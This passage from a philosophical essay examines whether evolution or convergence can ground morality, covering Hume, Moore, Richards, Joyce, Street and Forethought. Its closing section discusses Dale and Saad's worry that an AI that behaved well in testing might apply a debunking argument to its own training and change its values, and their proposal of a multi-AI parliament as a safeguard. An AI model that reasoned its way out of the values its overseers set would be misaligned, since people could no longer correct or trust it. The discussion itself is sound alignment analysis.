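Cheating in software can be much harder to see. A 2015 contest challenged programmers to write code for nuclear inspections that would look sound to expert readers but secretly falsify the results. The winning program could identify an object with very little fissile material as a warhead, so a country could have taken credit for dismantling weapons it still had. Future AIs may be able to prove their intentions to one another, but Assadi sees no strong reason to expect technology to help honesty more than deception.

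Strong defence would make such agreements unnecessary. Some hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because for thousands of years farmers could not reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will isolate groups of galaxies in a similar way. Shulman argued that groups could compete hard until they were safe and only then pursue their own values, the earliest such argument Assadi knows of. If they did, competition would end with many different values surviving, and no group would face further pressure to agree with the others.

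### Whether people would agree if they could choose

If competition did end, values would depend on what people decided, and they might still decide alike. The research organisation Forethought considers how likely this is in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), part of William MacAskill's essay series on improving the long-term future, *Better Futures* (2025). Forethought doubts that most people with power would both arrive at the correct moral view and want to act on it, even under fairly good conditions.

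In reply to Christiano, Forethought agrees that patient people may come to own more of the world, but notes that they can be patient about anything, including a misguided ideology or their own pleasure. Someone may also lock in a set of values before patience has made much difference. In the example where the patient group's wealth grows at 3 per cent and everyone else's at 2, the patient group has only about 2.6 per cent of all wealth after 100 periods.

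Forethought also doubts that present agreement will last. People with very different outlooks all value health and wealth because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, people will turn to what they want for its own sake, and differences in values that matter little now may lead to very different outcomes. For example, a life designed for the greatest pleasure may look nothing like a life designed to satisfy as many desires as possible.

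Greater wealth might make people more generous, since most want only a limited amount for themselves. Forethought finds little sign of this so far. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a return of 5 per cent, but they give away about $50 billion. Some selfish desires may also have no limit, such as the desire to own more galaxies than a rival.

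The essay's main argument is a dilemma about the nature of morality. If there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks, they might seem very strange to most people, who might learn them without caring. If moral belief always motivates, people might avoid learning them. If there are no such facts, nothing outside people's own preferences leads them to the same values. Even two people who both wanted to fill the universe with pleasure would have to agree on which experiences were best and which physical structures produced them most efficiently. Forethought thinks human preferences are too vague to settle such questions.

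Someone who believes in moral facts could answer that the arguments for the true view may be much better than the arguments against it, or that a good experience makes whoever has it recognise that it is good. Forethought takes this possibility seriously. It thinks that humans, aliens and AIs are more likely to largely converge, or hardly to converge at all, than humans are to agree only with each other. Anything in the world strong enough to bring all humans to such a precise agreement would probably affect other minds too.

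Another reply is that Forethought sets a very high standard, because it asks whether people would agree closely enough to achieve most of the value the future could hold. Two civilisations could disagree completely about the best use of a galaxy and still agree that nobody should torture children. That shared morality would be thin, but it is all that many people mean by a universal morality.

People who disagree can also trade. If one group wants a pleasant, familiar utopia and another wants as much happiness as possible, the first could take the Milky Way and the second all the other galaxies within reach, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. Partly because of arguments like these, MacAskill now estimates that if humanity survives, the future will be 5 to 10 per cent as good as it could be. His earlier estimate was less than 1 per cent.

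But bargaining also makes threats possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat animals unless he gives her what she wants. Forethought points out that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. In that case, selection would work against anyone known to care about things that others could harm, unless they could show that they were unable to give in, like some of the agents that Miller and colleagues describe.

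## Whether anyone ought to value what evolution favours

Suppose that patience, bargaining or competition eventually produced one morality everywhere, and astronomers received messages from a thousand civilisations that all lived by the same code. Someone on Earth who disliked the code could still ask why she should follow it, and she could not answer that question by finding more civilisations that did.

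### Hume's gap and Moore's question

David Hume noticed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality describe God or human affairs and then, without explanation, start telling readers what they ought to do. He thought they should give a reason for the change. His point leads to the following argument about evolution.

1. The conclusion of a valid argument can't introduce a relation that is missing from the premises.
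2. "Ought" expresses a relation that is missing from every statement about what was, is or will be.
3. So purely factual statements are never enough to prove that anyone ought to do something.
4. Statements about what evolution has favoured, or will favour, are purely factual.
5. So they are not enough to prove that anyone ought to do something.

Logicians have found odd exceptions to Hume's claim that no "ought" follows from an "is". Arthur Prior pointed out that if tea-drinking is common in England, it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. The inference is valid, but its conclusion gives nobody a reason to act, so Hume's claim still holds for any "ought" that could guide conduct. Facts still matter to moral decisions. A doctor who already believes that she ought to relieve pain needs to know which drugs work. Evolutionary ethics needs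 at least one moral premise like hers, and its defenders have to explain where they got it.

One way to conclude that we ought to value what evolution favours is to define "better" as "more evolved". Spencer often wrote as if the two meant the same thing, and the philosopher G. E. Moore attacked him for it in *Principia Ethica* (1903).

1. Suppose that "good" means "more evolved".
2. Then anyone who understands the words will find the question "This conduct is more evolved, but is it good?" as pointless as "He is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?"
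3. People who understand the words perfectly well can still wonder whether more evolved conduct is good.
4. So "good" does not mean "more evolved".

Moore thought the same question stayed open for every natural property, including pleasure, which was Spencer's final standard. He concluded that goodness is not a natural property, and he gave the name "naturalistic fallacy" to the mistake of defining it as one.

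That conclusion goes too far, because Moore's question shows at most that two expressions differ in meaning. They might still refer to the same property, just as "water" and "H₂O" differ in meaning but refer to the same substance. Someone who understood both terms could once have wondered whether water was H₂O, and chemists discovered that it is. But a defender of evolutionary ethics would need evidence comparable to the chemists', who could use the structure of H₂O to explain why water boils, freezes and dissolves salt. Evolutionary success would have to explain in some similar way what makes things good, which is hard to reconcile with cases like the male langurs that succeed by killing infants.

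Curry, who led the study of cooperation in 60 societies, reviewed several versions of the naturalistic fallacy and argued that none of them is an obstacle to an ethics based on Hume's theory. That theory treats values as projections of human desires, and moral values as projections of desires that aim at the common good. Evolution then explains why people have such desires. This is a respectable position, but it makes morality depend on desires that an agent with a different history may lack.

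### If you want your values to last

Another reply accepts Hume's gap and takes the missing premise from the agent's own wishes. Heylighen and Turchin used the wish to survive, and Principia Cybernetica Web adds that values must be consistent with natural selection. On this view, people who want their values to last should choose values that can.

People usually want their own values to last, not just any values. The Shakers, an American Christian sect, held their property in common, gave women and men equal standing and practised celibacy, so they had no children. They had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have only a handful. A Shaker who cared most about communal life had a good reason to give up celibacy, since the rest of the faith might then have lasted. But to one who thought celibacy was central to the faith, giving it up would have meant losing the faith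 sooner.

So the conditional reply gives people a reason to protect their values, for example by recruiting, teaching or compromising on what matters less to them, but not to exchange those values for whichever ones will win. It gives no reason at all to someone who doesn't care whether her values outlive her. A nurse in a besieged town can think it worth relieving pain today even if she expects everyone there to be dead in a month.

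In an online debate that also included Tyler and Yudkowsky, one participant tried to derive a much stronger conclusion from a similar premise. He claimed that two acts of will, the desire to exist and the desire to be rational, are enough to overcome Hume's objection. He argued that a rational being would want its principles to hold for everyone, so its wish to exist would become a wish for everyone to go on existing together, and it would be compassionate. A critic replied that some beings may not prefer to exist, and that others may not care whether their principles are universal. He also asked whether the argument assumed an agent too weak to get what it wanted without help. This is a good question, because an agent that can survive alone could want to exist and reason perfectly, yet not need anyone else.

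Another participant in the debate wanted to end evolution instead of following it. He expected a superintelligent machine to outcompete him whatever he valued, so he hoped for a system that would dominate all competitors and let him live. The defender of compassion compared this to hovering a space shuttle at an altitude of ten kilometres, which works only until the fuel runs out. The defender may be right that such a system could only hold off evolution temporarily, but a person who dislikes where evolution is heading can agree and still prefer to delay it for as long as possible.

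### Richards's defence of evolutionary ethics

Robert Richards, a historian and philosopher of science at the University of Chicago, made a bolder defence of evolutionary ethics in 1986. Five critics responded, and Richards restated his arguments and replied to each of them in *Justification Through Biological Faith*. Ruse (The New Atlantis, 2017) places him with Spencer and Julian Huxley among those who deny or play down the distinction between "is" and "ought".

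He asks readers to suppose that selection among relatives and groups has led people to care about their community's welfare, to help those in distress even to their own disadvantage, and to approve when others do the same. He wants to show that moral conclusions follow if this happened, and doesn't try to prove that it did.

In one argument, Richards compares moral reasoning with logic. People everywhere use modus ponens, the rule that lets them infer B from A and "if A, then B". Richards holds that they have also evolved to use a practical rule that lets them conclude "I ought to do it" from "this action enhances the community good". On his view, a woman who sees a child drowning and concludes that she ought to try to save it has reasoned validly from a fact to a duty. He defends the rule in the same way he says philosophers ultimately defend the rules of logic, by showing that it fits the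 inferences people already consider sound.

William Hughes, one of the critics, objected that rational people don't dispute the basic rules of logic but do dispute moral principles. Richards cited a study of scientists with no formal training in logic. When the researchers presented the rules schematically, 11 per cent failed to recognise modus ponens as valid, and almost 60 per cent failed to recognise modus tollens, which infers "not A" from "not B" and "if A, then B".

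This is a good answer to Hughes because it shows that people can dispute a sound rule. But a teacher could correct the scientists by asking them to find a case where the premises are true and the conclusion false. It is much less clear how to correct a man who sees the drowning child and agrees that saving it would benefit the community, but denies that he ought to do it.

Richards has a separate argument for people who dispute the rule itself. He says that anything fundamentally of a certain kind ought to act in the way characteristic of that kind, so humans, who evolved to be moral creatures, ought to act morally. A later critic objected that this "ought" only expresses a prediction, as in "thunder ought to follow lightning". If no thunder comes, we are surprised, but nobody has done anything wrong. A man who walks past a drowning child may surprise us in the same way, but Richards still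 has to show that the man is to blame.

The word "fundamentally" is also a problem. The philosopher Alan Gewirth pointed out that natural selection has given people murderous impulses too. Richards replied that his theory can tell altruistic acts from murderous ones because they come from different selection pressures and motives. It can, but that doesn't settle which inherited motive people ought to act on. *Evolution to Autonomy* similarly argues that the biological origins of greed and religious feeling don't determine how people ought to reconcile the two.

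Even if all of Richards's arguments succeed, they apply only to creatures with the right evolutionary history, and they leave the content of morality largely to culture. He thinks an Inca priest who sacrifices a virgin every year for the sake of the community can be a very good man. He also declines to call either side of the abortion debate immoral, as long as both care about the community and disagree only about who belongs to it.

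His theory doesn't imply that anyone should value whatever evolution favours next, either. He admits that selection might one day remove altruism towards strangers. He also imagines descendants, *homo californensis*, who call "if it feels good, do it" the highest moral principle, and says they would be moral in name only.

### If people already valued evolution

If Cannell is right that "we do value evolution in and of itself", that would supply Hume's missing premise, because people would already care about evolution. The evidence about family size makes this hard to believe, but Principia Cybernetica Web defends a version of it, arguing that fitness is a value built into our genes and that food, safety, sex, curiosity and love are instances of that value.

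A desire can evolve because it increased fitness without being a desire for fitness, as the use of contraception shows. In the debate about compassion, one participant insisted that everyone already cares about evolution, since people enjoy food and avoid pain, and would not exist if their ancestors had done otherwise. Another answered that he was glad to exist, but that this gave him no loyalty to evolution, because it would eventually eliminate him and his species.

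Cannell's remark is more plausible if "evolution" means the open-ended growth of knowledge and culture. Julian Huxley valued something like this, and so does Goertzel, which gives them a reason to promote it. If everyone alive valued it, they would all have that reason. But a machine that cared only about paperclips would not, and the people who valued this growth could still wonder whether they were right to.

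### Why call a common endpoint moral?

Tyler thought convergence might supply part of the argument missing from these replies. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, he suggested that if evolving civilisations have a universal moral attractor, either our own civilisation is heading towards it or other agents heading towards it will destroy or absorb us. If we reach it, our descendants will probably sympathise with the final values, which will have grown out of ours. If others reach it, their values may have little to do with ours, and ours may turn out to have been what he called an "early negative moral mutation".

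Yudkowsky asked Tyler to imagine that nearly all biological species except humans wanted to become "orgasmium", beings that do nothing but feel as much bliss as possible while machines look after them. He asked why this should count as a fact about morality, when it might just be a sad truth about the psychology of most aliens. Tyler replied that it would be a fact about morality if "morality" means values, because a great many creatures would have those values.

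This disagreement is partly about the meaning of "morality". Tyler uses the word as historians do when they describe the morality of the Vikings, who admired successful raiders. A reader can learn what the Vikings admired without learning that she ought to become a raider. Yudkowsky was using the word as people do when they are deciding how to live. Tyler can use it in the historian's sense, but then he can't claim that people ought to accept the endpoint because it is called moral.

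The prediction could still matter in practice. If most civilisations shared one set of values and destroyed any that didn't share it, it would be prudent to learn those values, much as a traveller learns the local laws. Tyler went further and regarded convergence as evidence of moral truth, though he accepted that the relativists would be right if rerunning history produced radically different moralities each time. Whether convergence is evidence of moral truth depends on why the same morality keeps appearing.

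### Morality as a useful illusion

The replies to Hume so far have tried to use evolution to support moral conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* distinguishes this project from evolutionary metaethics, the study of what evolution implies about the nature of morality. Some philosophers in that field think evolution undermines moral beliefs.

In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* (1986), Ruse and the biologist Edward O. Wilson complained that philosophers treated moral principles, like mathematical ones, as eternal truths that owed nothing to human evolution. They argued instead that people "function better if they are deceived by their genes" into believing in an objective morality that binds everyone (quoted in Epoché Magazine's *Can Evolution Debunk Our Moral Beliefs*).

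A woman who finds a purse full of money may talk herself out of returning it if she thinks honesty is just a feeling she happens to have. If she thinks that keeping it would be wrong whatever she felt, she is more likely to return it, and her neighbours are more likely to trust her. Selection could therefore favour a belief in objective duties even if there were none. Ruse concluded that there are none, though he argues in The New Atlantis that this doesn't make everything permissible. He has also suggested that people would stop being moral if they all realised that objective duties are an illusion. He has been saying publicly for decades that they are, with no obvious effect on public morals. Perhaps few people believe him, or perhaps their moral feelings don't depend on a belief in objective duties.

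The argument has a gap, because useful beliefs are often true. For example, selection favoured animals that could tell where cliffs were, and there were cliffs to avoid. Ruse can reply that noticing cliffs is useful only because cliffs exist, whereas believing in objective duties would be useful whether or not there were any. This difference matters, but it shows only that the belief could have evolved without being true. An article in Epoché Magazine goes further, expressing doubt that we can learn anything interesting about the nature of morality from the facts of evolution.

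### Joyce and the belief pill

The philosopher Richard Joyce argued in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006) that evolution leaves moral beliefs unjustified, which is different from showing that they are false.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, illustrate evolutionary debunking with an example inspired by Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and you discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The discovery doesn't show that you are wrong, and one species of baobab does grow wild in Australia. But you no longer have any reason to trust the belief until you have checked it in some other way. In Joyce's argument, natural selection plays the part of the pill. It gave people a capacity for moral judgement because this helped them cooperate, and we can explain the resulting beliefs without supposing that any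 of them are true.

One objection is that the same reasoning would undermine everything else we believe, since evolution also shaped our capacity for arithmetic. Joyce's defenders can answer that arithmetic was useful because it was correct. If two lions enter a cave and one leaves, a man who thinks the cave is empty may be killed before he has children. To explain why subtracting correctly would have helped him, we have to assume that one lion was still inside. We don't seem to need to assume any moral facts to explain why honest people find partners.

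Someone who thinks moral facts are facts about cooperation will disagree. On that view, honesty attracted partners because it was good for cooperation, so moral beliefs, like beliefs about lions, were useful because they were true. This view avoids the pill objection, but its defenders have to explain why agents who don't need to cooperate should care about such facts.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

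Sharon Street's dilemma, also published in 2006, is a related argument against realism, the view that some things are good or bad independently of what anyone thinks or wants.

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Ancestors who cared whether their children survived, for example, left more descendants than those who didn't.
2. According to realists, there are truths about value that don't depend on anyone's attitudes.
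3. Either selection had no tendency to push people's values towards these truths, or it had one.
4. If it had none, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if our values were mostly right. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat.
5. If it had one, realists need to explain it. The natural explanation is that our ancestors reproduced better because they could detect truths about value.
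6. But there is a simpler explanation. Valuing children leads parents to feed them, and fed children grow up. The truth of the value plays no part in this.
7. So realists must either accept that our values are probably mistaken or defend an inferior scientific explanation.

David Enoch's realist reply tries to explain why our values fit the truth without claiming that our ancestors detected anything. Suppose that survival is generally good. Selection pushed people towards valuing survival, because those who valued it tended to survive. It therefore brought their values close to the truth, and the fit is not a coincidence.

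The weak point is the assumption that survival is good, which is itself a belief that selection gave us. Enoch can fairly say that we always have to rely on some beliefs to check others, as when we use our eyes to find out how well eyes work. But an eye test can show that our eyes work badly, whereas Darwin's imagined bees could confirm their own values by reasoning that the good of the hive matters most, that selection led them to value it, and that their readiness to kill their brothers is therefore close to the truth. If humans and bees can both certify their own values this way, and those values conflict, we can't use the method to decide which species is right.

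Street is a constructivist. She thinks truths about value depend on the attitudes of those who value things. Roughly, these truths are what would survive a suitable procedure of reflection on those attitudes. If she is right, our values don't need luck to match the truth. Dale and Saad compare this with etiquette. Nobody worries that evolution may have left us with false beliefs about the rules of etiquette, because those rules depend on our attitudes and would have been different if our attitudes had been.

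Constructivism has its own difficulties. Evidence about evolution can count against a moral belief even on the constructivist view. Someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong, for example, might drop the belief after reflecting on all the facts, including how it evolved. Dale and Saad also point out that constructivism's central claim, that moral facts depend on attitudes, doesn't itself seem to depend on attitudes, so selection may have misled us about that too. And if different evolutionary histories lead to different attitudes, constructivism implies that they can lead to different moral truths. There would then be no morality binding on all agents unless reflection would lead them all to the same attitudes.

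### Would agreement among species be evidence?

Moral realists could perhaps defend their view by appealing to convergence. If many species evolved separately and reached the same moral beliefs, perhaps the best explanation is that the beliefs are true.

The first requirement is that the species reached these values separately. The defender of compassion argued that it had arisen independently in the teachings of Zoroaster, the Buddha, Laozi and Jesus. A critic answered that compassion had evolved once, in mammals, and that four human teachers were not four separate cases. Others thought that wolves and birds would be more informative. In *Moral realism*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one suggestion was that people converge when they reflect because they share an evolutionary background. Another was that they converge because they are conformists, in which case we shouldn't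 expect to agree with societies we have never met.

Even separate origins aren't enough. Agreement supports the truth of a belief only if the agreement would be less likely were nobody tracking the truth. We can write this as

odds after = odds before × P(agreement | tracking) / P(agreement | no tracking).

"Tracking" here means that moral beliefs respond to moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Suppose we start by giving tracking a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and then discover ten intelligent species that evolved separately. The table shows how three possible findings would change these odds. The probabilities are invented.

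| What all ten species believe | Probability if tracking | Probability if not | New chance of tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours should be returned | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% |
| The powerless deserve protection, and selection gives no reason to expect this | 0.3 | 0.03 | 53% |
| The same, but all ten species care for helpless young | 0.3 | 0.2 | 14% |

Agreement about returning favours adds no evidence, because game theory leads us to expect it anyway. The same is probably true of much of what Curry and his colleagues found in human societies. Agreement about protecting creatures that can neither help nor harm anyone would be much stronger evidence, unless it was a side effect of something else all ten species shared, such as parental care.

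The separately evolved eyes of octopuses and vertebrates are excellent evidence that there is light, because eyes would be useless without it. Similarly, agreement about returning favours is evidence of the repeated dealings, between creatures that can recognise each other, that made returning favours useful. The agreement supports a realist who means nothing more than this by moral truth. But a realist who means duties that would bind even a creature with no need of partners needs agreement that repeated dealings don't explain.

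This implies, oddly for evolutionary ethics, that the best evidence of moral truth would be agreement on values that evolution doesn't favour. Dale and Saad report that Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue similarly that evolution undermines our egoistic values but not impartial concern for everyone's good, which selection would hardly have promoted. But Cofnas devotes a chapter to how belief in universal benevolence might have arisen for reasons unrelated to its truth. If he is right, even a value that reduces fitness can have an origin that gives us no reason to trust it.

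### Debunking and the values given to AI

Debunking arguments matter in practice to anyone who has to choose values for a powerful AI. Dale and Saad observe that if natural selection has made human values deeply and irreparably mistaken, nobody can make even a reasonable guess about which values to choose. Telling the machine to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, doesn't avoid the problem, because that decision also rests on human values. They find such sweeping arguments less plausible than narrower ones, such as an argument that targets only our preference for our own species.

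An AI could also apply the argument to itself. It would know that people chose its initial values, that natural selection produced those people, and that people often influence one another's values in ways that have nothing to do with truth. Its training might look to it much like Joyce's pill. A system that behaved well in testing might later meet this argument and change its values. Dale and Saad doubt that designers could prevent this by hiding the argument, since a capable system would probably work it out or find it online. Training the system to accept all such arguments would be worse, because many of them are bad.

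They conclude that it is safer for an AI to change its values too little than too much, because a wrong response to a debunking argument could make a safe machine dangerous, while a correct one would not make a dangerous machine safe. They therefore propose a parliament of AIs with very different outlooks, perhaps a utilitarian, a believer in strict duties and a defender of common sense. It could act only when most or all of its members agreed. If an argument converted one member, the usual result would be inaction, which people could correct.

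This depends on how different the members are. Dale and Saad's simplest illustration uses three copies of one language model, trained further to take different positions. The copies may all accept the same bad argument, and their agreement would then be no better evidence than agreement among species that inherited a belief from a common ancestor.
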